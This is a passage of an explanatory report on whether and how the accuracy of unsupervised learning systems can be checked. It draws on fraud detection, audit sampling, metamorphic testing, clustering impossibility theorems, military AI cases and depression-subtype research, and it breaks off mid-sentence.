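# Checking the accuracy of unsupervised learning systems, and what explanations can and cannot show

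## Training without labels, and what it means to check a system

Machine learning builds software by having an algorithm adjust the numbers inside a model until the model fits a body of data, instead of having a programmer write out the rules. In supervised learning, each data point has a label, which is a recorded right answer, and training pushes the model's outputs towards the labels. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels, so the algorithm can only look for structure, such as which points resemble each other, which stand apart, and which features tend to occur together.

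A bank that wants to detect card fraud has a record of each payment, with the amount, merchant, time and perhaps device. To train a supervised fraud detector, it needs a set of past payments that someone has marked "fraud" or "not fraud". An unsupervised algorithm is trained on the same records without those labels. It can still learn, for instance, that most customers buy groceries in the daytime and that few buy five phones in an hour, but the category "fraud" is not in its data.

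A label is also different from the fact it records. If a thief pays for a train ticket with a stolen card number, the payment is fraudulent even if the cardholder never notices. Such facts, which determine whether an output is right or wrong, are usually called ground truth. Labels are records of ground truth, and they can be late or mistaken. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026), a Visa and Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of card payments, reports that fraud labels are expensive, typically arrive days after the payment, and are noisy when automatic rules assign them. A bank that trains a system without labels may therefore still be able to find out which payments were fraudulent, which matters for the common argument that nobody can check such a system's output.

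Even when training uses no labels, people decide which data to collect and what the training should reward. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that these choices amount to human supervision. For example, a photographer who centres an object in the frame has already helped to pick it out. Odaibo (2019), in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?*, wanted to drop the term because the data themselves always act as the supervisor. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, chose all the parameters of several standard models, including neural networks, without looking at the labels, and attached the labels only at the end. The results were similar to those of ordinary training. They do not recommend the procedure for practical use, but offer it as evidence that the two kinds of training differ less than they seem to. The ordinary distinction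 still holds if it means only that supervised training uses recorded answers and unsupervised training does not.

Some business writing also uses "unsupervised AI" to mean a system that acts without human oversight, which has nothing to do with labels. A bank can let a model trained on labelled payments block cards with nobody on duty, and it can have an analyst review all the output of a label-free method. This report uses "unsupervised" only to mean trained without labels, because only that meaning bears on whether anyone can check a system without recorded answers.

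### Four tasks for unlabelled data

Clustering assigns a group number to each payment in a set, using a row of numbers that describes the payment. In the popular k-means method, the user picks the number of groups. The algorithm places that many centres among the data, assigns every payment to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Chandrahas and colleagues ran k-means on 590,540 payments from IEEE-CIS, a public fraud benchmark, and got three groups. They kept the fraud labels out of the clustering and checked them afterwards, finding fraud rates that ranged from 2.1% to 8.4% across the groups. Even in the group with the highest rate, more than nine in ten payments were legitimate, and the algorithm had output only group numbers, with no estimate of risk.

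Those clusters came from the output of representation learning rather than from the raw records. Representation learning turns a record with many fields of different kinds into a short list of numbers, so that similar records get similar lists. In CARTA the list has 16 numbers. During training, the system makes two copies of each payment and blanks out some fields at random in each. It then adjusts the network so that the two copies get lists close to each other and far from those of other payments, and so that the original record can be rebuilt from the 16 numbers. This is called self-supervised learning because the training target comes from the data itself rather than from a person.

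Researchers usually test a representation by measuring how well a very simple classifier performs with it. On a metric where a perfect score is 1 and random guessing scores about 0.035, the classifier scored 0.206 using the 16 numbers and only 1% of the labels, compared with 0.134 using the raw fields and all the labels. A stronger supervised model scored 0.616 using the raw fields and all the labels. Chandrahas and colleagues accept that a bank with plenty of labels and one fixed task should therefore train on the labels.

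Anomaly detection puts out a score for how unusual each payment is. A common method, Isolation Forest, cuts the data at random, again and again, until each payment sits alone. A payment of €9,000 at four in the morning soon stands by itself, while a €30 supermarket bill takes many cuts to separate from its neighbours. The algorithm repeats this over many random "trees" of cuts and computes

s = 2^(−h/c),

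where h is the average number of cuts the payment needed and c is the number to expect for a sample of that size. A payment that needs the expected number scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores about 0.71.

Unusual payments can be legitimate, though, such as when someone buys a wedding ring, and competent thieves buy ordinary things. The average fraudulent card payment in Europe in 2024 was €76, an amount unlikely to stand out, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and European Central Bank (ECB). This gap between unusual and fraudulent shows up in *SilIF* (2026), where Gopalakrishnan ran Isolation Forest on the same benchmark and used the labels only for grading. On the same kind of score as before, it reached 0.126, well above guessing but far below what labels make possible. A refinement that also used the pattern of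 cuts raised this to 0.134. On a second, simulated set of payments, the same refinement lowered the score from 0.0137 to 0.0093, which Gopalakrishnan would have had no obvious way to notice without some labels.

A generative model learns from a large body of examples and produces new ones that could plausibly have belonged to it. *TransactionGPT* (2025), from Visa's research arm, describes a model that was trained on billions of real payments and generates future payments from a given history. The right answer is less clear here, because a customer who bought petrol this morning might next buy lunch or a train ticket, and a good model should allow for both. The same system also detected anomalous payments better than a model already in production, so one model can serve several of these tasks.

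### Where language models fit

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a generative model of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous amount of text. The text itself supplies the correct token, so pretraining is self-supervised. Lao notes that most researchers count self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it and does not reliably answer questions.

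Developers then change the model's behaviour in several further stages, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this later training, describes in order. The model first learns to imitate demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses from people or other sources. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces pairs of answers, people say which they prefer, and training rewards the preferred kind. A smaller network that predicts people's preferences often replaces the people. The last stage uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether software passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives much the same account.

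Not every developer uses every stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using checkable rewards instead of human feedback in one part of training, because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt there. This avoided the need for a separate reward model and the errors it would make. But a mixture of stages is normal. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning alongside more than ten trillion tokens of text, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra credits improvements both to the pretraining data and to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

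Current language models are not purely unsupervised, because they are also trained on demonstrations and stored correct answers, which are effectively labels. Preferences are harder to classify, since they record what somebody liked, and people can like a wrong answer.

### Accuracy, calibration, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the ground truth on a stated set of cases, so it depends on how common each kind of case is in that set. The EBA and ECB count about 17.06 million fraudulent payments in 2024 among roughly 111.05 billion made with European cards, or 0.015%. A detector that labels every payment honest would have been about 99.985% accurate that year and caught no fraud. On the IEEE-CIS benchmark, where 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, the same detector would be 96.5% accurate. This is why the fraud studies above measure how well a method ranks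 fraudulent payments ahead of honest ones, rather than its accuracy.

Calibration measures how closely a system's confidence in its outputs matches actual outcomes. A fraud detector is well calibrated if, among the payments to which it gives an 80% chance of fraud, about 80 in 100 turn out to be fraudulent. A useless detector can also be well calibrated. One that gave every payment a 0.015% chance of fraud would have been almost perfectly calibrated for Europe in 2024, but it would have lacked discrimination, the ability to give fraudulent payments higher scores than legitimate ones.

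Robustness is how well performance holds up when the input or the surroundings change. For example, a merchant's name might arrive in capitals, a date might come in the American order, or a database might stop responding. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes rephrased requests and mild shifts in the data among the changes worth testing. Reliability is broader. It is the tendency to stay accurate across the conditions in which people will use the system. Good results on last year's payments are some evidence of reliability, but they may not hold because fraudsters change their methods.

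These properties can diverge even when accuracy is improving fast. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that used software tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks required web research and work with files, while others involved simulated customer requests such as refunds and changed bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail on purpose. After each agent finished, they also asked it how confident it was.

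Accuracy rose substantially across the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues define as an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence, rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on the customer-service tasks and very small on the more open-ended ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency improved less, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, and stronger models have appeared since.

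Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by scoring each task (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averaging over all tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore differ in consistency. Suppose one always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while another solves every task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. A user can learn which 20 tasks not to give the first agent, but can't predict when the second will fail. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

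### Explaining, validating and verifying

People often confuse explanation with interpretability when they discuss whether to trust a system. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output, for instance that the late hour and the unfamiliar merchant raised a payment's fraud score. It is post-hoc if the model or a separate method produces it after training. Interpretability is a property of the whole model. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its entire calculation, as with a rule that adds two points for a foreign merchant and one for a new device, and flags any payment with three points.

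Validation tests whether a system performs well enough for its purpose on representative cases, such as a sample of last month's payments whose true status investigators have since determined. Verification establishes that an output is correct, or that a system has a stated property, through a check that does not depend on trusting the system. To verify a single suspicious payment, for example, the bank might call the cardholder to ask whether she made it.

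## The argument that unsupervised systems cannot be checked

The case against checking a system trained without labels is short enough to set out in full:

1. To check a system's accuracy is to compare its outputs with right answers.
2. A system trained without labels has no right answers to compare its outputs with.
3. Nothing else is evidence that its outputs are correct.
4. Therefore, nobody can check its accuracy.

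Premises 1 and 2 rule out a direct comparison. Premise 3, which people tend to leave unsaid, rules out indirect evidence as well.

One version of the argument appears in *Unsupervised Learning*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, where James, Witten and colleagues (2013) write that "there is no way to check our work" because the true answer is unknown. They are referring to exploratory research, in which researchers look for patterns without trying to predict anything in particular. In supervised learning, by contrast, researchers can hold back some labelled data and test how well the model predicts the labels.

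Software engineers call a similar difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is any mechanism that can verify whether a program's output is correct. In *METTLE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to clustering, where a correct grouping may be infeasible to find or may not exist. They treat this as a reason to look for other kinds of test, so they accept something like premise 2 and reject premise 3.

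The boldest version of the argument is in a trade press article, TechTarget's *The pitfalls of unsupervised AI*. It says supervised models "fail detectably" because people can compare their predictions with known outcomes, while unsupervised models have no such mechanism and can degrade for months unnoticed. Priya Iragavarapu of the consulting firm AArete told TechTarget that there is "no ground truth to grade against". This goes well beyond the textbook's remark about exploratory research, since it concerns systems already used in banks and hospitals.

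The same article contains a counterexample. Nina Owens of Publicis Sapient, a technology company, describes unsupervised models whose lists of prospective customers over-represented some demographic groups and excluded others. Further analysis revealed the problem, so the models' failure was detectable.

### Labels for training and labels for checking

Premise 1 is close to a definition of accuracy. The argument looks sound only if "right answers" in premise 2 shifts in meaning between answers recorded in the training data and the facts themselves. If it means recorded answers, the premise is true by definition, but somebody might still be able to get the answers later. If it means the facts, the premise would support the conclusion, but it is false for card fraud, because a thief either made the payment or did not.

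In the clustering and anomaly-detection studies described earlier, researchers kept the fraud labels out of training and used them only to check the results. Supervised detectors also classify new payments that have no labels yet. Their mistakes can be found only if someone later learns which payments were fraudulent, and a bank with that information can use it to check either kind of detector.

Some unsupervised systems are much harder to check than others. A bank can often check its system by choosing some payments at random and paying investigators to call the cardholders. Sampling can also work when there are too many outputs to check individually. TechTarget quotes Brian Behe, of the security firm RIIG Technology, on a security centre whose analysts faced hundreds of thousands of alerts a day and could not evaluate each one. That is a serious problem for anyone who has to act on every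 alert, but a team with 300,000 alerts can still examine 400 at random and estimate how many of the rest are false.

Sometimes the answers exist but are late, hidden or beyond the checker's ability. Late answers only delay the check, but hidden ones can distort it. A bank, for example, knows only about the frauds that somebody noticed, and the unnoticed ones may be of a different kind. A manager who reads no Japanese cannot grade a translation into Japanese, but could ask a colleague who does.

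Hidden facts are a particular problem in intelligence work. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, discusses Lavender, an Israeli military tool that, according to press reports, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Membership is a matter of fact, so a right answer exists, but the people who know it have good reason to conceal it. Media investigations found that some analysts confirmed Lavender's recommendations with one piece of human-sourced intelligence instead of the customary two, and that others accepted them with no corroboration.

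Some outputs can also be right or wrong only for a particular purpose. Xie and colleagues point out that two users can look at the same cluster and disagree about whether its members are similar. A shop might sensibly divide its customers into three groups for planning deliveries and eight for writing advertisements. Until someone says what the clusters are for, nobody can check their accuracy, because there is no standard they could fail to meet.

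Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, extends this to machine learning in general. Yang proposes assuming that the true answer never exists "as a universally accessible object", and training and testing models on several partial answers from people with different views. The idea came from work on ambiguous medical data, where it has some appeal. Yang also allows people to adopt the assumption when a true answer does physically exist, so it is better read as a working method than as evidence that such answers are missing. It would suit card fraud poorly, because a bank has to decide which customers to refund.

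### What an audit of 400 payments can show

Suppose a bank uses a system trained without labels to sort payments into "suspicious" and "clean". An auditor draws 400 of last month's outputs at random, investigators establish the facts about each payment, and 20 outputs turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate is 20/400, or 5%.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also needs a range. One way to get it is to exclude true error rates that would rarely produce this result. If the true rate were below about 3.1%, a sample of 400 would contain 20 or more errors less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 7.6%, a sample would contain 20 or fewer errors less than 2.5% of the time. Excluding these rates leaves a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8%. The width depends mainly on sample size, so 400 outputs give almost as precise an estimate for ten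 million payments as for a hundred thousand.

The calculation does not depend on how the system learned, so it would be the same for a supervised detector or a human clerk. The result is valid only if the auditor chooses the sample at random and the investigators get the facts right. If the investigators mistakenly count 2% of the correct outputs as errors, about 8 of the 20 apparent errors would be their own mistakes. The result also applies only to last month's payments.

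Rare errors are much harder to measure. What the bank most wants to know is how much fraud gets through, so suppose the auditor now draws 400 payments that the system passed as clean and finds no fraud among them. If a fraction p of all passed payments is fraudulent, the chance of drawing 400 without a single fraud is

(1 − p)^400.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the missed-fraud rate is below 0.75%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n cases with no errors.

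If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, that limit is far too coarse. If a useless system passed every payment, only 0.1% of the payments it passed would be fraudulent, and a sample of 400 would contain no fraud about two times in three (0.999^400 is about 0.67). To show that fewer than one passed payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, investigators would have to examine about 30,000 passed payments and find no fraud. At the European fraud rate of 0.015%, they would need 20,000 clean results just to show that passed payments are no more often fraudulent than payments in general.

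False alarms are easier to count, because a detector flags relatively few payments and investigators look into many of those anyway. So a bank can know fairly precisely how often its alarms are wrong while having only a vague idea of how much fraud it misses. Premise 2 is probably true of fraud only to this extent. But the difficulty comes from the rarity of fraud and the cost of investigating, so it affects supervised detectors too.

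### Evidence without right answers

Where nobody can get the right answers, the argument depends on premise 3. Software testers met this problem long ago in programs that involve no learning at all. Xie and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the sine of an angle. A tester may not know the correct value for some awkward angle x, but she does know that

sin(x) = sin(π − x).

She can run the program on both angles. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and she has found a fault without knowing either correct answer. This is metamorphic testing, which checks the relation between outputs instead of checking each one against an oracle.

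A bank could do something similar with its fraud detector by recording every amount in its data in cents instead of euros, which changes no fact about any payment. If the detector passes a payment when amounts are in euros but flags it when they are in cents, one of those outputs must be wrong, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

So premise 3 is false as stated. A violated relation proves an error, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that returned zero for every angle would pass the sine test. Some methods try to estimate accuracy without labels, but they need assumptions about how a system's errors arise.

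### Labels that are wrong or stand in for something else

The contrast in the trade press also overstates how easily supervised systems can be checked. Their mistakes can be found only when outcomes are known, and some outcomes never are. A lender that rejects an applicant does not learn whether she would have repaid the loan, so its repayment records don't show which rejections were mistaken, however many labels its model was trained on.

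Even when labels become available, they may be wrong. Christopher Combs of the consultancy Columbus told TechTarget that labels are "frequently biased by whoever's doing the labeling", which casts doubt on the article's claim that supervised errors surface. If the labels come from an automatic rule for flagging fraudulent payments, a model that reproduces the rule, including its mistakes, will score perfectly against them.

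A label can also record something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a bank labels a payment "fraud" whenever the customer disputes it. A train ticket bought with a stolen card then counts as honest if the cardholder never notices, while a phone counts as fraud if the customer who bought it later lies and disputes the payment. A system's accuracy against this label is its accuracy at predicting disputes. For some purposes that may be close enough to its accuracy at detecting fraud, but the bank cannot work out how close from the score alone.

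A system can make the same kind of substitution in the evidence it uses. Toh and Ayoub describe SKYNET, a US intelligence programme that searched phone location data and other metadata from Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled to regions with known terrorist activity for his reporting. He had made those trips, but they were a poor indicator of membership.

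### How Maven's image detectors learned

TechTarget's main example of the dangers of unsupervised AI is Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to find objects of interest in drone and satellite imagery. The official record suggests that TechTarget's description of Maven is mostly wrong, though the programme would be a very worrying example if the description were right.

Project Maven was planned as ordinary supervised learning. The first tasks listed in its founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), were to organise "a data-labeling effort" and to develop or acquire algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video. In the department's news story *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017), Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, said the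 immediate focus was 38 classes of object. A commercial labelling company would help his staff label the imagery for training.

Maven continued to depend on labels as it grew. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over its image work in 2023. When it invited bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million, the agency said that Maven's computer-vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling" (NGA, 2024). The start-up Enabled Intelligence won the contract, and Breaking Defense calls the work a foundational capability for Maven in particular. Toh and Ayoub, whose report TechTarget cites on Maven's risks, also list the contract among notable purchases.

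Maven now includes more than image detectors. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the target-recognition models from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines their detections with radar, intercepted signals and other data. The platform also uses a large language model, and such models learn partly from unlabelled text. Much about Maven is secret, so it may have other components that learn without labels. But the models that find and name objects in images learned from labels, and CSIS describes human analysts reviewing the labels those models produce.

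People have also measured how accurate the detectors are. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's target-identification tools correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in falling snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. Measuring this required knowing which objects were tanks. The figures are old, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now lists improving Maven's models to "meet or exceed" human performance as one of its successes, but gives no numbers. Anyone who tested only in good weather would have missed the drop in snow, so training on labels did not by itself make the failure detectable.

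The worst error that people have linked to Maven concerned what a building was used for, which is a different question from whether an object is a tank. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a US missile struck a primary school in Minab. Early reports put the dead at more than 170, most of them children, and a United Nations mission later reported 157. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary military assessment found that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school, but that US intelligence maps did not show the change.

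AI's role is still unclear. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, and notes that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. If the preliminary assessment is correct, the relevant failure was an out-of-date record. Someone checking the target list against the same maps would have marked the school as a correct target.

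## Whether clusters can be right or wrong, and how they are tested

Whether clusters can be wrong depends on what they are used to claim. The building in Minab was a school whatever the maps showed, but it is less clear that there is a correct way to group data, since different purposes can call for different groups. Clusters made only to serve a purpose can be judged only by how useful they are. But scientists who publish clusters are usually making a claim about the world that others can try to refute. Doctors who report that a disease has four subtypes, for example, are claiming that it has four, rather than three or none.

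### Eight shops on a road

Suppose eight shops stand along a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24. On a map they look like two towns, but each town can be split into two pairs, with the shops in each pair a kilometre apart. A firm building depots would want the shops grouped into the two towns, while a firm whose staff carry parcels on foot would want the four pairs.

The k-means method described earlier searches for the grouping with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared distances between each shop and the average position of its group. When the two towns are the groups, their average positions are 2 and 22, and each town contributes 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, for a total of 20. With four pairs, every shop is half a kilometre from its group's average, and the total is 8 × 0.25 = 2. With eight groups of one shop each, it is 0. Splitting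 a group never raises the sum, so choosing the number of groups with the smallest sum would lead to one shop per group. The sum can be used to compare two ways of making four groups, but it cannot show that four is the right number.

Analysts therefore use scores that also take account of the distance between groups. One of these is the silhouette, which Xie and colleagues describe as widely adopted. Let a be a shop's average distance to the other shops in its group, and b its average distance to the shops in the nearest other group. The shop's silhouette is

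s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which runs from −1 to 1. With two groups, the shop at kilometre 0 has a ≈ 2.67 and b = 22, so its silhouette is about 0.88. The average over all eight shops is also about 0.88 for the two towns, against 0.66 for the four pairs.

Another common score, the variance ratio or Calinski-Harabasz index, divides the spread between groups by the spread within them and adjusts for the number of groups k and points n:

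CH = [(T − W)/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)].

Here W is the within-cluster sum of squares, and T is the same sum with all the points in one group. For the shops, T is 820. The index is 240 for the two towns and about 545 for the four pairs, which is its highest value for any number of groups.

The silhouette is higher for the towns and the variance ratio is higher for the pairs, and both calculations are correct. The pairs have a low silhouette because the next pair is only a couple of kilometres away, but a high variance ratio because the members of each pair are so close together compared with the length of the road. Each score measures how well a grouping fits one idea of a cluster, and the user has to choose which idea to use.

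### Three conditions that no method can meet

Perhaps a better method would settle the matter. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that there is a limit to what any method can do. He considered methods that take a table of distances between points and return a set of groups, with each point in exactly one group. He then set out three conditions that such a method might be expected to meet:

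- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the groups. It should not matter whether the table is in kilometres or miles.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of grouping the points, some table of distances makes the method return it. The method rules out no answer in advance.
- **Consistency:** if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the method returns the same groups. Stronger evidence for a grouping should not overturn it.

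The theorem is that no method meets all three conditions. An example with three shops shows why. Suppose a method did meet the conditions. By richness, it keeps the shops separate for some table of distances between them, say 5, 6 and 7 km, and groups them all together for another, say 1, 2 and 3 km. Dividing the first table by ten gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 km, and by scale invariance the shops stay separate at those distances.

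If those distances are stretched to 1, 2 and 3 km, consistency requires the shops to stay separate, because each shop is its own group and so every distance lies between groups. But the method puts the shops together at exactly these distances. The actual numbers don't matter, because the first table can always be shrunk until all its distances are smaller than those in the second.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with versions of single linkage, a method that keeps joining the closest points until some rule tells it to stop. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2018) lists the three stopping rules he used, each of which fails one condition. For example, if the method stops at two groups, it can never return the four pairs, so it is not rich. If it joins only shops within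 1.5 units of each other, it finds the pairs when the table is in kilometres but nothing when the table is in metres, so it is not scale-invariant.

The remaining rule joins shops that are closer together than a set share of the longest distance in the table. At 5%, the limit for the eight shops is 1.2 km, and the method returns the four pairs. Suppose the second town's shops move to kilometres 100, 101, 103 and 104. No distance within a pair has changed, and no distance between pairs has shrunk, so a consistent method would still return the four pairs. But 5% of the longest distance is now 5.2 km, so this method returns the two towns.

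Here the condition looks more doubtful than the method, because with the towns 96 km apart, two groups is a better description than before. Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, give a larger example, with points drawn from eight bell-shaped clouds. A common rule for choosing the number of groups gave eight. After they changed the distances in a way that consistency permits, the same rule gave two, with a weaker case for four. They also object to richness, because a method that can return any grouping can fit any sample, so the user learns little from a good fit about the population the sample came from.

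K-means, probably the best-known clustering method, fails two of the three conditions. It is not rich, because it returns only groupings with the number of groups the user picked, and Kleinberg showed that it is not consistent either. In their earlier paper, Kłopotek and Kłopotek conclude that nobody can write a valid list of conditions without first stating what kind of cluster they expect.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the conflict arises because consistency implicitly prevents any other grouping from becoming preferable to the original after the distances change. They therefore suggest scoring groupings instead of judging methods. Consistency then requires only that the original grouping's score does not worsen when points within each group move closer together and separate groups move further apart. Another grouping's score may improve by more.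 With scale invariance and richness also rewritten as conditions on scores, the three conditions are compatible.

One score that meets the conditions divides each point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, then averages the results. A lower score is better. With the best choice of centres, the score is about 0.10 for the two towns and 0.33 for the four pairs. Ackerman and Ben-David show that several other scores also meet the conditions, so the conditions alone do not determine which score to use.

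Another way to avoid the theorem's limit is to let the method return a tree, in which small groups sit inside larger ones. This is called hierarchical clustering, and its output for the eight shops can contain both the pairs and the towns. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (September 2026), Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues rewrote Kleinberg's conditions for such trees and proved that methods can meet all of them. Tightening a group may reveal smaller groups inside it, and a tree can show these while keeping the original group.

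Uncountably many such methods exist, and some produce trees that contradict each other. But any finite collection of them agrees on groups that are far enough apart. A version of single linkage is one of these methods, but several other popular ways of building trees are not. Even if everyone accepted the same tree, the delivery firm would still have to decide at which level to cut it.

A related theorem applies to representation learning, in which a list of numbers represents each record. Researchers often want these numbers to be disentangled, meaning that each one tracks one independent cause of variation in the data. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Suppose two independent hidden traits, wealth and caution, shape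 people's payments and follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are then also independent and follow that curve, so payments that arise from wealth and caution can look exactly like payments that arise from the sum and difference. A representation that separates one pair must mix up the other, and researchers cannot tell which pair is real from payment data alone, however much they collect.

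The proof covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the proof does not account for structure that real data may have, and that a method with suitable built-in assumptions could still find the true causes. Kleinberg's theorem is similarly limited because it concerns how a method behaves on every possible table of distances. It does not show whether a particular hospital's patients fall into separate groups.

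### Testing a set of clusters

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* that many clustering algorithms return groups from any data, including data that contain none. An analyst can test whether there are any groups by simulating many data sets of the same size from a single bell-shaped distribution, clustering each one, and recording its best silhouette or variance ratio. If 45% of the simulated data sets score at least as well as the real one, the real score is no evidence of groups.

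A score better than almost all the simulated ones rules out only the kind of cloud that the analyst simulated. For example, ages spread evenly from 20 to 80 do not follow a bell curve, so a large enough sample would pass the test even though there are no gaps between groups of ages. A failed test does not prove that there are no groups either, because a small sample may contain too few points to reveal them.

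Analysts can test whether clusters are stable by leaving out some of the data, running the whole procedure again, and counting how many points are still grouped with the same points as before. If dropping one patient out of 200 reshuffles the groups, they are too unstable to support a theory. But groups can be stable without being real. If k-means is set to find two groups in a single long, cigar-shaped cloud of points, it will cut the cloud across the middle nearly every time.

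New data provide a harder test, since a pattern that arose by chance in one sample is unlikely to appear in another. A researcher can assign new patients to the old groups and check whether each group has the same symptoms as before. However, a grouping can pass this test even when there are no separate groups. Someone who divides adults into "tall" and "short" at 170 cm will find in any new sample that the tall group is heavier, because height and weight are related, even though there is no gap in height at 170 cm.

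Testing groups on the same data that formed them can easily mislead. Suppose the spending of 100 customers follows a single bell curve, and an algorithm splits them at the middle into high and low spenders. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is about 13 times the standard error used in an ordinary significance test. The difference would be highly significant, but only because the algorithm sorted the customers by spending.

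Holding back some customers for testing does not help if the analyst divides them at the same spending cut-off and then compares the groups' spending. Selective inference techniques correct the statistical test for the way the algorithm chose the groups. A simpler remedy is to compare the groups on something not used to form them, such as how many customers leave the following year.

Metamorphic testing also works on clustering systems. Shuffling the rows of a customer file, for instance, should not change who is grouped with whom. Kuroda and colleagues prove that a hierarchical method that always joins exactly two groups at a time cannot pass this test in general. When three points are all equally far apart, such a method has to join two of them first, and only their order in the file can determine which two.

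Xie and colleagues wrote 11 general relations of this kind and tried them on six common clustering systems. They let users choose which relations matter for their work, so a violation may mean that a system is unsuitable for that work even if its code has no bug. Kleinberg's scale invariance and consistency are also relations between outputs. His theorem implies that a user who requires both must accept a method that can never return some groupings. As with the sine test, passing these tests does not show that the output is right.

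Outside evidence is usually the most persuasive. Cancer researchers who cluster tumours by their genes often check whether patients in the resulting groups survive for different lengths of time. The fraud rates in the Visa study's clusters are similar evidence. A clear difference shows that group membership carries information about something people care about, but not that the groups are separate, since patients at opposite ends of a continuous scale may also have very different prospects.

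### The search for kinds of depression

A much-discussed study of depression shows how differently these tests can turn out for the same clusters. A doctor can diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may share few symptoms. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for "biotypes", subtypes based on the brain instead of symptoms. They used scans of people at rest to measure how closely activity in each of 258 brain regions rose and fell with activity in every other region, which gave about 33,000 numbers per person.

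They searched for groups among 220 patients from two sites, all of whom had failed to improve on at least two antidepressants. They kept only the numbers that correlated most strongly with symptoms, fewer than 200 of the 33,000. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of brain measurements and the weighted sum of symptoms that correlate most strongly with each other. This produced two brain scores for each patient. One correlated with loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other with anxiety and insomnia. Each brain score had a correlation above 0.9 with its matching symptom score.

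Hierarchical clustering on the two brain scores gave four groups, or biotypes, each containing 20% to 34% of the patients. Drysdale and colleagues chose four largely because that number gave the highest variance ratio. Patients in biotypes 1 and 4 were more anxious, while those in 3 and 4 had more trouble feeling pleasure.

Several checks went well. When 50 patients were scanned again some weeks later, 90% fell into the same biotype. Drysdale and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell patients of each biotype from healthy people, and the classifiers were right 86% of the time on a separate set of 125 patients and 352 healthy people.

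The most striking evidence came from treatment. For five weeks, 124 patients received transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. The share of patients whose symptom score fell by more than a quarter differed greatly between the biotypes:

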